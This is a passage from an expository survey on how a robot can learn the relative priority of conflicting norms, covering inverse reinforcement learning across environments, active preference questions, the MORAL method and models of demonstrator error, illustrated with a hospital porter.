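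The mazes show how much the choice of environment matters when the agent makes no errors and the learner sees its choice in every cell. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent whose choices vary in a known way. The learner again chooses environments from a fixed list, but it can't tell which are informative until it has a rough estimate of the reward, so it tries each one in turn and then chooses whichever would add the most information where its estimate is weakest.

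Villin and colleagues proved that after n rounds, the loss from acting on the learned reward, in the worst environment on the list, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This rate does not depend on the length of the list. In their tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. One competing method, from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also had the learner choose environments but had no such guarantee.

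### When two environments are enough

The learner may not need many environments if the demonstrator's errors follow a known formula. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied an agent that follows the Boltzmann model, with a rationality parameter the learner knows. They showed that even perfect knowledge of the agent's behavior in one environment doesn't determine its reward, because the learner can't separate how much the agent values an action itself from how much it values where the action leads.

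For example, if a hospital lift always goes to the laboratory, a porter who takes it may like the ride or may want to reach the laboratory. If engineers reroute the lift, his next choice helps show which motive he had. A robot that had wrongly inferred that he liked the ride would keep taking the lift even though it no longer went to the laboratory.

Suppose there are 10 situations with 4 possible actions in each, so the reward consists of 40 unknown numbers. The agent's behavior supplies only 30 independent facts, because the four action probabilities in each situation must sum to one. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation, which correspond to how good the agent's prospects are from there. A second environment adds 10 more unknown prospects, but all 40 rewards must be the same in both environments. This gives 40 equations for the 20 unknown prospects, which is enough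 if the equations differ enough from each other.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a researcher can check. Two environments identify the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if

rank of [ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ], stacked over all actions a, = 2|S| − 1.

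Here T₁(a) is the table of probabilities for moving between situations when the agent takes action a in the first environment, γ₁ is the discount factor there, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of situations. The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2|S| unknown prospects, and one always remains undetermined because adding the same bonus everywhere doesn't change behavior. Two copies of the same hospital give a rank of at most |S|, so the second copy adds no new information. Two nearly identical hospitals may formally pass the test, but small errors in the estimated probabilities can then cause large errors in the reward.

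Cao and colleagues note that an error-free agent's behavior in one environment reveals very little about its reward. Amin and Singh made up for this by choosing a series of suitable environments. Cao and colleagues typically need only two, because their agent makes mistakes, and the learner can infer from the frequency of each mistake how much worse it was than the best action. This inference is only as reliable as the formula relating how often the agent makes a mistake to how much worse that mistake is.

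These results concern a learner that knows nothing about the reward in advance. The hospital robot has a much smaller problem because it lacks only the weights. Rolland and colleagues give a similar condition for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as violation costs are, and they point out that fewer features make the reward easier to identify. So the robot may not need a second hospital if the first one produces enough different conflicts. It does need one if the same norms are always broken together, as on the detour past the night ward, or if the porter cares about something that isn't on the robot's list.

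Observing more environments doesn't always reveal the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that no number of demonstrators can identify it when part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything they do. A porter may hate rainy days, but he can't make the rain stop, so his dislike never affects a choice. For norm priorities this gap is mostly harmless, because a robot that can't stop the rain either doesn't need to know how much he dislikes it. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when two environments are enough to predict the right behavior in a third, which can be possible even if the reward remains partly unknown.

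More recent work confirms the limits of watching one environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that they also apply when situations and actions vary continuously, and that rewards in situations the demonstrator never reaches cannot be determined either. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same problem in economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from a series of choices.

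Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes that with one environment the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". The learner then needs an assumption about the form of the reward, or a known payoff for one action in every situation. Economists studying when a bus company replaces engines can use the price of a new engine as that known payoff. The robot has no known payoff in a norm conflict, because every available action breaches a norm and the robot is still trying to learn how serious each breach is.

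### Can anyone arrange the conflicts?

A hospital won't alter its building to study a porter, but supporters can reply that the learner often only has to choose among existing situations, such as different shifts, wards and deadlines. Where it does need to change something, the change may take little effort. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily vary the weight or position of an object and a driving simulator can vary the road conditions, while each demonstration takes up a skilled person's time.

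People also face varied situations in everyday life. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. This is good evidence that data from trips through many different streets can improve predictions at scale, but it doesn't prove that the project learned the travelers' actual trade-offs.

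Sometimes people have not been observed in varied situations. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has changed little, so past behavior shows almost nothing about how people would respond to a much lower one. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used a model to predict their behavior under other taxes. A hospital could do the same for norm conflicts that have never happened, but its predictions would depend on the model's assumptions.

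A more serious problem is that a new situation may change which norms apply, as well as the conflict between them. All the results above assume that the demonstrator's reward stays the same across environments, but many norms apply only in particular places. If the robot follows the porter from the ward to the emergency department and sees him push past a patient, the porter may have weighed the same norms differently because the sample was urgent, or staff may have right of way there.

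Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) give a similar example from traffic research in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. A driver who seems to avoid a toll road may dislike the toll, have a school deadline, lack a suitable vehicle, have incomplete information or be avoiding congestion caused by others, or the GPS record may have a gap. They conclude that transport researchers still have limited evidence from actual interventions and from applying findings from one road network to another.

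The best reply is to change one thing at a time. The robot can watch the same porter in the same corridor on days when only the deadline differs. This makes the norms more likely to stay the same, but it gives up some of the variety that the method needs.

Staging a conflict also raises an ethical problem. To find out whether the porter would push past a patient to avoid a 12-minute delay, someone would have to put a slow patient in his way when a real sample is nearly due. The patient may be harmed, or the sample may arrive late. The hospital could use an actor and a dummy sample, but if the porter realizes this, his choice has no more consequences than an answer to a hypothetical question.

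Another option is to test the porter with smaller risks. A porter who would push past one patient to avoid a 12-minute delay should also accept a one-in-ten chance of pushing past one to avoid a 1.2-minute delay. Both choices test whether the ratio is above or below 12, but the second has a tenth of the expected harm. However, it works only if the porter knows the odds and treats a tenth of the risk as a tenth as bad. The safest option is to wait for conflicts that occur naturally. If four well-placed ones are enough, waiting may be practical for two norms, but a robot with twenty norms would need many more.

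### What happens when the porter slips

The remaining objection is that the proofs assume a demonstrator who makes no errors, or whose errors follow a known formula. In the search for the porter's ratio, a single error can mislead the learner. Suppose his true ratio is 10 and the learner has narrowed it to between 5 and 20. In a conflict with a delay of 12.5 minutes, he should push past, but he misreads the clock and gives way, so the learner concludes that the ratio is at least 12.5. In the next three conflicts, with delays of about 16, 14 and 13 minutes, he correctly pushes past each time. The learner ends up with a ratio between 12.5 and 13.4, which excludes the true value but is consistent with everything the learner observed.

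Repeating each conflict reduces this risk, so conflicts of the same size are useful when the porter makes errors. If he errs on one day in ten, independently each time, the majority choice over three days is wrong about 3% of the time. The four-step search then takes 12 conflicts instead of four. A learner can also treat every ratio as possible and lower the probability of some after each choice, so that later evidence can correct an early mistake.

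Villin and colleagues found that their guarantees still hold when the demonstrator falls short of the behavior they assume, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. This is reassuring if the porter slips only occasionally. But if the corridor clock runs slow and he trusts it every day, he will make the same error each time the conflict is repeated, and the learner will mistake his false belief about the time for a priority.

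## The view that people should be asked about constructed dilemmas

Supporters of asking want the robot to learn priorities from dilemma queries, which are questions or tasks that make norms conflict so that a person has to choose which one to follow. A slow clock can mislead a learner that only watches the porter, but it doesn't affect his answer when someone asks whether he would push past a patient to avoid being 12 minutes late, because the question states the delay.

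### Why ask

Asking about a described conflict is much faster and safer than waiting for one or staging it. Four well-placed conflicts might take four months to occur, and each puts a patient or a sample at risk, while four questions take a minute or two. A question can also describe something that has never happened in the hospital, such as a fire alarm that fills the corridor with patients while the porter is carrying an urgent sample.

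The learner can also choose each question to reduce its remaining uncertainty. Amin and Singh's learner chose environments the same way, but it had to find or build each one, whereas a questioner only has to write a sentence.

The dilemmas can also be put to patients the porter moves and doctors who wait for results. They may have views about which norm should take priority, and the porter's record contains none of their decisions. But a doctor's answers are evidence of the doctor's priorities, not the porter's, so the hospital has to decide whose priorities it wants the robot to have.

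The drawback is that an answer has no consequences, so what the porter says and what he does may differ.

### Invented choices in economics

Economists had a similar shortage of informative records when they studied how people travel and shop. They call observed choices revealed preferences and answers about hypothetical choices stated preferences. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in a paper on travel between cities, list four weaknesses of observed choices. The data don't cover services that don't exist yet. Researchers may not know which options a traveler considered, and they measure some attributes of a service with error. Some attributes also hardly vary or always vary together. If the fast trains are also the comfortable ones, researchers can't tell from ticket sales whether passengers are paying for speed or comfort.

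A survey can separate such linked effects because its designer decides what each option contains. The detour past the night ward always causes both lateness and noise, but a questionnaire could offer the porter four detours, which make him either 3 or 9 minutes late and wake either nobody or one person. Suppose he gives a push a weight of 10, each minute of lateness 1 and a woken sleeper 4. He then accepts every detour except the one that makes him 9 minutes late and wakes someone, because 9 + 4 is more than 10. Since he accepts the 9-minute delay when nobody wakes, the woken sleeper must be why he rejects the other detour.

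Morikawa and colleagues kept the observed choices and fitted one model to both kinds of data. The model accurately reproduced the overall travel patterns observed. A hospital could likewise use questions to separate the weights, then check the result against the porter's record.

Economists still disagree about these methods. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train write in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (2019) that marketing and policy analysts widely accept experiments in which people choose from hypothetical menus. Stated preferences are most controversial when economists use them to value things that nobody buys or sells. Nobody buys or sells a push in a corridor, so the robot's questions are a more disputed use of stated preferences.

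### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

Researchers in machine ethics turned to constructed cases for a different reason. They wanted machines to follow principles that ethicists agree on, and ethicists often agree about particular cases even when nobody has written down the principle behind them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that builds such principles from verdicts on cases.

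One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist uses whole numbers to rate how far each option, taking control or leaving the driver alone, would satisfy or violate various duties. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Both options score the same on avoiding a collision and on staying in lane, but taking control scores −1 on respect for the driver's autonomy and leaving the driver alone scores 1. The ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver alone. In another case, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is 2 points better on staying in lane and 2 points worse on autonomy, and the ethicist judges that the car should take control. Together, the two judgments show that autonomy matters but that staying in lane takes priority over it.

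The program looks for a rule that agrees with every verdict. It starts with a rule that counts each option as preferable to the other. It then adds minimum requirements, such as "at least 1 point better on staying in lane", until the rule no longer favors any option the ethicist rejected. If a requirement also excludes an option the ethicist chose, the program adds an alternative set of requirements that the option meets. After six cases, the rule had five such sets, and an option had to meet only one. For example, an option could qualify by being better at preventing collisions, or by being better at keeping to the speed limit without being more than 1 point worse at preventing harm. The harm requirement came partly from a case in which the ethicist would leave alone a driver who was speeding to take a passenger to hospital.

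GenEth does not allow for noise. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program treats this as a sign that the description is incomplete, and the ethicist has to add a relevant feature or use a finer scale. In the hospital, this could reveal an exception to norm A that nobody had mentioned. But if the ethicist had misread one of the cases, the program would still require a difference between them.

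Anderson and Anderson tested a program's rules for four subjects, including driving and reminding patients to take medication, on 28 dilemmas. Five ethicists gave 140 answers and agreed with the program on 123 of them, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time, and the program had already learned from about 60% of the dilemmas. The other four ethicists agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. No dilemma had a majority against the program. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that the principle used by an earlier medical system, MedEthEx, covered all 18 possible combinations of three duties after training on just four.

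Anderson and Anderson write that they chose rules instead of weights because they had already proved that linear weights can't capture how duties interact. Their six driving cases don't show this, because a weight of 2 on staying in lane and on preventing harm, with 1 on each of the other duties, gives the right verdict in all six.

The six cases also leave an important priority open, because in none of them does staying in lane conflict with preventing harm. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a person, and taking control would pull the car back. The rule favors taking control, which is better for staying in lane, but it also favors leaving the driver alone, which is better for preventing harm. Weights don't resolve the conflict, since some sets of weights that fit the six cases favor one option and some favor the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases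 can't cover everything and that more would refine the rule. The ethicist would have to judge a case like this one, and GenEth's help feature suggests which kinds of case to add.

### Choosing the next question

Suggesting useful cases is a simple form of active learning, in which the learner chooses its next query based on what is still uncertain. Later programs do this by assigning a probability to every possible set of weights. The program considers many possible comparisons, predicts how someone with each set of weights would answer, and presents the comparison with the best score. After the answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to sum to one.

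There are two common ways to score a comparison. Volume removal picks the comparison whose answer should rule out the most of the distribution over the weights. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used volume removal to learn how people want a simulated car to drive, and found the weights faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions. Information gain picks the comparison whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. When people never make mistakes, both scores are highest for a comparison whose answer splits the remaining probability in half.

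For example, suppose the robot knows only that the ratio of w_A to w_B is between 1/16 and 16. It asks the porter, "one breach of A or k of B?", and he says which he would rather commit. The ratio is at least k if he prefers the k breaches of B, and at most k if he prefers the breach of A.

The range from 1/16 to 16 spans eight doublings, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1. The robot therefore starts with k = 1, asking the porter to choose between one push and one minute of lateness. The porter's actual ratio is 10, so he would rather be a minute late, and the range shrinks to between 1 and 16. The next two midpoints are 4 and 8, and he would rather be late both times. After three answers, the robot knows that the ratio is between 8 and 16, which is within a factor of two.

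The logarithmic scale matters because the robot is learning a ratio. If it had halved the range on an ordinary scale, its first question would have been about 8 minutes. For a porter with a very low ratio, three such answers would have left a range from 1/16 to about 2, a factor of 33.

### What one wrong answer does

If the porter mishears the first question and says he would rather push, the robot concludes that his ratio is below 1. Its next question uses k = 1/4, which it can phrase as a choice between four pushes and one minute of lateness. He correctly chooses the minute, and does so again when the choice is between two pushes and one minute. The robot ends up with a ratio between 1/2 and 1, when the true value is 10, so it would push patients aside to save a minute.

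More questions of this kind won't help, because the robot never again asks about ratios above 1. The only warning sign is that every later answer pushes the estimate up against the top of the range.

A noise model lets the robot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose it divides the range into its eight doublings, gives each the same probability, and assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. After the same mistake, it still gives ratios above 1 a probability of 10%. The next two questions are the same as before, but the porter's answers raise that probability to 28%, because they are what someone with a high ratio would say. The first question now splits the probability most evenly, so the robot asks it again. This time he answers correctly, and the probability of a ratio above 1 rises to 78%. After three more correct answers, about ratios of 2, 4 and 8, the robot gives the range from 8 to 16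 a probability of 89%.

If the porter had made no mistake, this robot would have put 88% probability on that range after three answers. It therefore needs four extra questions to make up for one wrong answer, whereas the robot without a noise model never recovers. As with repeated conflicts, asking again helps only if the porter's mistakes are independent.

### Questions that people can answer

People are also more likely to make mistakes on some questions than on others. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can tell the two apart.

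When a question has two possible answers, its volume removal score depends only on the probability that the program gives to one of them, averaged over all the weights. The score is highest when that probability is one half. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score, because the program considers both answers equally likely. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at another question before it reaches one with identical options.

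Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average over the weights of H(answer, given the weights).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome that is sure to happen. A good question is one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the program can't predict.

Suppose the robot has narrowed the porter's ratio to either 8 or 12, which are equally likely, and assumes that he follows the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5. It could ask him to choose between one push and 10 minutes of lateness. The violation costs of these options differ by 2 whichever ratio is true, so he gives the right answer 73% of the time. If it asks about ten pushes and 100 minutes instead, the costs differ by 20 and he is almost always right. The two questions score equally under volume removal,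 since P is one half for both. The information gain is about 0.16 bits for the smaller question and almost 1 bit for the larger one.

But a real porter might not find the larger question easier. It is easier under the Boltzmann model because the difference between the options is ten times as large. If he thinks in proportions, choosing between ten pushes and 100 minutes is as hard as choosing between one push and 10 minutes. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

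Information gain still did better than volume removal in their experiments. In four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users, it learned faster and led to fewer wrong answers. Letting users answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. They then asked real people 30 questions each, 15 chosen by each method. Fifteen people took part in simulations of a car and of a robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve worked with a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behavior learned from those questions.

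Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the program should stop asking questions. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the porter's time, the program should stop as soon as no available question is useful enough to outweigh its drawback.

### MORAL: norms from demonstrations, priorities from questions

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so questions alone are a slow way to learn a complicated reward. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues therefore combined questions with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also combined the two, and again found that choosing questions by information gain worked better than choosing them by volume removal.

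Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) developed MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), a program that learns norms from demonstrations and priorities from questions. Unlike the hospital robot, it isn't given the norms in advance.

The program begins with demonstrations from several demonstrators, each of whom follows a particular norm. For each demonstrator, it uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to imitate the demonstrator, while the other learns to tell the imitation from the original and supplies a reward function for the demonstrator's norm. The program rescales the reward functions so that a single answer can't rule out too many weights at once. Engineers can add another reward for the agent's main task.

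The program then has to learn how much weight to give each reward. It starts with every set of non-negative weights up to a fixed total size equally likely, and repeats the following steps:

1. It trains an agent on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average of the weights it currently considers possible.
2. It compares pairs of the agent's own recent runs and keeps the pair that scores best on volume removal.
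3. It asks an expert which of the two runs is better.
4. It uses the answer and a Boltzmann model of the expert to update the probabilities of the weights.

Peschl and colleagues first tested this on a simulated emergency. Six people are lost in a burning room, represented by a 6 by 6 grid, and the agent has 75 steps to find them. It also earns a reward for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher in the corner. The agent learned the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations by another program that only rescued people. The simulated expert always preferred the run that saved more people, and considered the fire only when the numbers were equal. This is a strict ranking, although MORAL can learn only weights. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After ten questions, it already saved everyone consistently, but spent less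 time on the fire.

An older method that learns a single reward from comparisons saved almost as many people after 1,000 questions, but spent only about 12 steps fighting the fire. It had neither the demonstrations nor direct access to the reward for fighting the fire, so it had to rely on the extra questions instead.

The second test was closer to the porter's job. The agent had 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, with 12 of each. It also had to avoid stepping on eight vases. One demonstrator helped people, another cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. The simulated expert wanted the agent to divide its work in a given ratio, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned. With 25 questions for each ratio, most of the trained agents came very close to what the expert wanted.

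This test is harder than it looks, because no set of weights describes such an expert. Someone who wants a ratio of 3 to 1 to 1 would prefer a run with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned over one with twelve deliveries, five people helped and five tiles cleaned. MORAL did well even though its model of the expert was wrong.

Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent. They removed the delivery reward and had the expert always prefer the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators had avoided vases and the expert could only change how much weight each demonstrator received. This protection works only if every demonstrator behaves safely.

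The questions can also change only the weight MORAL gives to each demonstrator's reward, not the weight of each norm. If the same porter follows both A and B, his demonstrations produce one reward that mixes the two norms, and no question can change the balance between them. To adjust that balance, the hospital would need one porter who only gives way to patients and another who only hurries. The hospital robot avoids this problem because it already has A and B as separate norms.

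Peschl and colleagues tested whether choosing the questions helps by comparing MORAL's choices with random pairs of runs. The agent's behavior came closer to the expert's ratio as the number of chosen questions increased, but when the pairs were random, 50 questions gave a worse result than 25. Peschl and colleagues suggest this happened because all the pairs come from the agent's current behavior, so a random pair often contains two similar runs.

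They then replaced some of the answers to 50 chosen questions with random ones. Performance dropped sharply when 10% of the answers were random and more slowly after that. At 30%, chosen questions still did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. But a random answer to a two-way question is right half the time, so only about 15% of the answers were wrong at that level. The errors were also spread evenly over the questions, whereas a person would probably make more of them when the two runs are hard to compare. Peschl and colleagues point out that every answer came from a program and that people are unlikely to be as consistent.

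More recent methods address parts of the same problem. Karagulle and colleagues' 2025 method also learns weights from preferences, but for explicit logical formulas. MORAL requires labels showing which demonstrator produced each demonstration, and Peschl and colleagues hoped later programs could do without them. Shah and colleagues' 2026 program works without them, but it doesn't ask anyone questions.

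### When random questions do as well

Active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, is risky if those answers are misleading. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that moral preferences often break the assumptions behind this method. People may change their minds as they think about unfamiliar dilemmas, they may not judge a dilemma by adding up the weights of its features, and they may answer the same question differently on different days.

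Keswani and colleagues tested these problems on simulated people who compared pairs of cases, much as a person might decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each case had between 3 and 15 features. In most of the tests, the simulated person gave each feature a weight and chose the case with the higher total. The program asked up to 50 questions and then predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

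They compared random questions with questions chosen by two methods. One method asks about the pair that the program's current weights rate most nearly equal, and the other uses information gain. Both methods beat random questions when preferences were stable, answers had no noise, and the program used the right kind of model. The table shows what happened when one of these conditions failed.

| Problem | Chosen questions did better | Chosen questions did no better, or worse |
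|---|---|---|
| Preferences change partway through | With few features or a small change, especially with information gain | With ten features and a large or late change |
| The person uses if-then rules, not weights | Slightly, with many features and information gain | With few features |
| The importance of one feature depends on another | When few features interact | When many do |
| The program doesn't know about some features | When few are missing | When many are missing |
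| The person slips when comparing totals | With information gain, even when slips were frequent | With nearly equal pairs, when slips were frequent |
| The person's weights vary from question to question | Only when the variation was small | At almost every level of variation tested |

A change of mind is particularly harmful because the program keeps relying on answers that no longer apply. Suppose the porter first imagines a push as a brush of the sleeve, then after twenty questions remembers a patient who fell and broke a hip. By then, the program is asking only about ratios close to its old estimate. Random questions still cover the whole range, so some of them will be useful.

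In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, the active methods did worst when people changed to completely new weights. With ten features, both methods then did about as well as random questions, or worse. With five features, information gain was ahead again within 20 questions of the change, on average. When people instead kept only their four most important features, both active methods recovered well.

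Choosing questions carefully still helped when the noise came from occasional mistakes, but it lost most of its advantage when the weights themselves varied. A porter who always gives a push a weight of 10 will usually get easy questions right, even if he sometimes makes a mistake. If his weight for a push is 6 at one moment and 14 the next, the program has no single value to estimate.

These results are a reason to choose constructed dilemmas carefully, but they don't justify abandoning them, since the random questions in these simulations were constructed dilemmas too. Random questions also gave less accurate results when too many features were missing or the person's weights varied too much, so switching to them would not have solved the problem.

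The simulations also suggest that the hospital robot's case is one of the easier ones, because active learning worked best with few features and the robot, with only two norms, has a single ratio to learn. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring a person's first few answers or giving them less weight, since the person may still be making up their mind. They also suggest using information gain with a broader range of models that includes if-then rules as well as weights. They note that most of these fixes require designers to know in advance what is likely to go wrong.

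A hospital could give the porter some practice questions and repeat a few at the end to see whether his answers become consistent. If they do, the robot can discard the practice round and choose its questions by information gain. If his answers keep changing, and especially if the robot has twenty norms to rank instead of two, random questions may work just as well and are simpler to set up.

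## The view that the demonstrator's failings must be modeled

Each method so far assumes something about how people make mistakes. Kasenberg and Scheutz's program treats every action in the record as permissible. Amin and Singh assume that the agent never errs. The questioning robot recovered from a misheard answer only because its designers assumed that one answer in ten is wrong. Supporters of modeling the demonstrator's failings argue that no learner can avoid such an assumption, because a choice is evidence of a priority only if the learner has some idea of how reliably people act on their priorities. They want designers to state the assumption, test it and change it when it fails.

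The inferred priorities can depend as much on the assumption about the demonstrator's failings as on the data. When the porter waits through a 4-minute delay on 99 days and pushes past on one, Kasenberg and Scheutz's program infers that a push is exactly as bad as 4 minutes of lateness. If the push was a lapse, a push could be as bad as 5 minutes of lateness, or as bad as 500.

### The Boltzmann model

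The most common assumption is the Boltzmann model, which several of the methods above already use:

P(a) ∝ exp(−β × violation cost of a)

The learner rescales these exponentials so that they sum to one over the available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. The choice is random when β is zero and almost always correct when β is large.

When there are only two actions, the probabilities depend on β times the difference between their violation costs. With β = 1, the porter avoids the worse action 73% of the time if it is worse by 1, and 99.3% of the time if it is worse by 5. The model therefore predicts frequent small mistakes and rare serious ones.

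For the porter who waited on 99 days out of 100, the model gives a number instead of a vague range, but only if the learner assumes a value of β. Waiting was 99 times as likely as pushing, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. If each minute of lateness has a weight of 1 and β is 1, a push must be worse than the 4-minute delay by 4.6, so it is as bad as 8.6 minutes of lateness. If β is 0.5, it is as bad as 13.2 minutes.

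The same formula is known in economics as the multinomial logit model, but Rawat and Rust explain that economists interpret the randomness differently. In their models, people always do what is best for them, and their choices look random only because they know things the observer doesn't. For example, on the day the porter pushed past, the patient may have waved him through without the camera recording it.

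Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so the porter's record can't show which is right. If the push was an error, the robot should never copy it. But if the porter was responding to something the robot can't see, the robot should find out what it was, because pushing past may be right on some days.

### Learning from slips

The Boltzmann model lets a learner estimate weights from slips on clear mornings, as the earlier example of dawdling and pushing showed. Suppose β is 1, norm A has a weight of 2 and norm B has a weight of 1. On a clear morning, the porter can comply with both norms or, for no reason, breach either A or B once. The violation costs are 0, 2 and 1, so their negative exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.368. The porter therefore complies on about 67% of mornings, breaches A on 9% and breaches B on 24%.

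The logarithms of 67/9 and 67/24 are about 2 and 1, so a learner can recover both weights from these frequencies.

This works only with a fairly careless porter. If β is 5 instead of 1, he breaches B on about one morning in 150 and A on about one in 22,000. At that rate, he would push a patient by mistake about once in 60 years of daily work. Villin and colleagues exclude agents that never err for a similar reason. In their setting, the randomness in the agent's choices is what makes the reward identifiable.

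The inference also fails if the slips come from inattention and don't depend on the costs. Suppose the porter breaches A on 9% of mornings because he daydreams and bumps into people. The hospital then parks spare beds along the corridor wall, which leaves less room to pass, and he bumps into someone on 18% of mornings. His lateness stays at 24%. The learner's estimate of the ratio between the weights falls from 2 to about 1.3, although the porter's priorities haven't changed.

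The designers can at least test this assumption. With β = 1 and a weight of 1 per minute, the model predicts that the porter dawdles for two minutes about 37% as often as for one, and for three minutes about 37% as often as for two. If two-minute delays are as common as one-minute delays, his slips don't depend on the weighted delay as the model requires, and the learner shouldn't use them to estimate weights.

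### Telling β from the weights

Even if the porter's errors do follow the costs, a learner can confuse an unreliable porter who has a strong priority with a reliable porter who has a weak one. The table shows two porters facing two dilemmas.

| Weights on A and B | β | Chooses one breach of B over one breach of A | Chooses two breaches of B over one breach of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5 | 73% | 27% |
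| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.25 | 73% | 71% |

In the simpler dilemma, the costs of breaching A and B differ by 0.2 for one porter and by 0.8 for the other. Multiplying each difference by that porter's β gives 1, so the two porters behave identically, however often the dilemma recurs. They behave differently when the breach of B is doubled. The reliable porter now usually breaches A, because the doubled breach of B costs 0.8 and breaching A costs 0.6. The unreliable porter still usually breaches B, because the doubled breach costs only 0.2, much less than the 0.9 for breaching A.

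The learner can also solve for the weights directly. The 73% implies βw_A − βw_B = 1, and the 27% implies βw_A − 2βw_B = −1. So βw_A is 3 and βw_B is 2, and the ratio of the weights is 1.5. The learner has to see conflicts of different sizes to do this, which is another reason to watch the porter in varied situations or ask him about them.

A learner that fixes β in advance can badly misestimate the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's program fixes β and also makes the weights sum to one. Suppose such a program sets β to 1.25, but the true values are those of the reliable porter. He breaches B in 73% of the simpler dilemmas, so the program estimates weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio of these estimates is 9, but the true ratio is 1.5.

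The designers can avoid this mistake by letting the weights take any size. With the same wrong β and both dilemmas, the program would infer weights of 2.4 and 1.6, which have the correct ratio. Villin and colleagues show that, in general, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, because an agent's behavior depends only on β multiplied by the reward.

In their setting, the learner's own agent also acts with some randomness, so it inherits the demonstrator's level of carelessness, and more demonstrations don't correct this. They prove a limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the mismatch, so a β that is wrong by 20% can do about four times as much harm as one that is wrong by 10%. But a hospital robot that always takes the action with the lowest violation cost needs only the ratio.

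### When attention differs between norms

The calculation above assumes that the porter is equally reliable about every norm. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance to the laptop is unimportant or the person didn't pay attention to it.

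Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature of the task its own β. In terms of norms, the formula becomes

P(a) ∝ exp(−β_A w_A v_A − β_B w_B v_B),

where v_A and v_B are the extents to which the action breaches each norm. If β_A is zero, w_A has no effect on behavior, so the demonstrations fit any value of w_A equally well.

Watching the porter in more situations doesn't help here. Suppose he gives a push a weight of 10 and a minute of lateness a weight of 1, but attends to patients only a tenth as well as he attends to the clock. Then β_A w_A is 1 and β_B w_B is also 1. A porter who gives both norms a weight of 1 and attends fully to both has the same two products, so the two porters behave identically in every corridor and every conflict. (A more general proof of this kind comes up under the question of whether behavior alone can separate priorities from flawed planning.)

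Merker and colleagues' solution is to change what the person attends to. Their method first looks for features the person may have neglected, based on the assumption that people who attend to a feature handle it consistently. If the cup stays upright in all ten demonstrations but passes the laptop at distances from 5 to 50 centimeters, the person probably attended to the cup but not the laptop.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so the method needs a standard of comparison. Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator for each possible combination of features, who attended to those features and ignored the rest. They recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when he ignored it. The method then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. The number of possible sets doubles with each added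 feature, so a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

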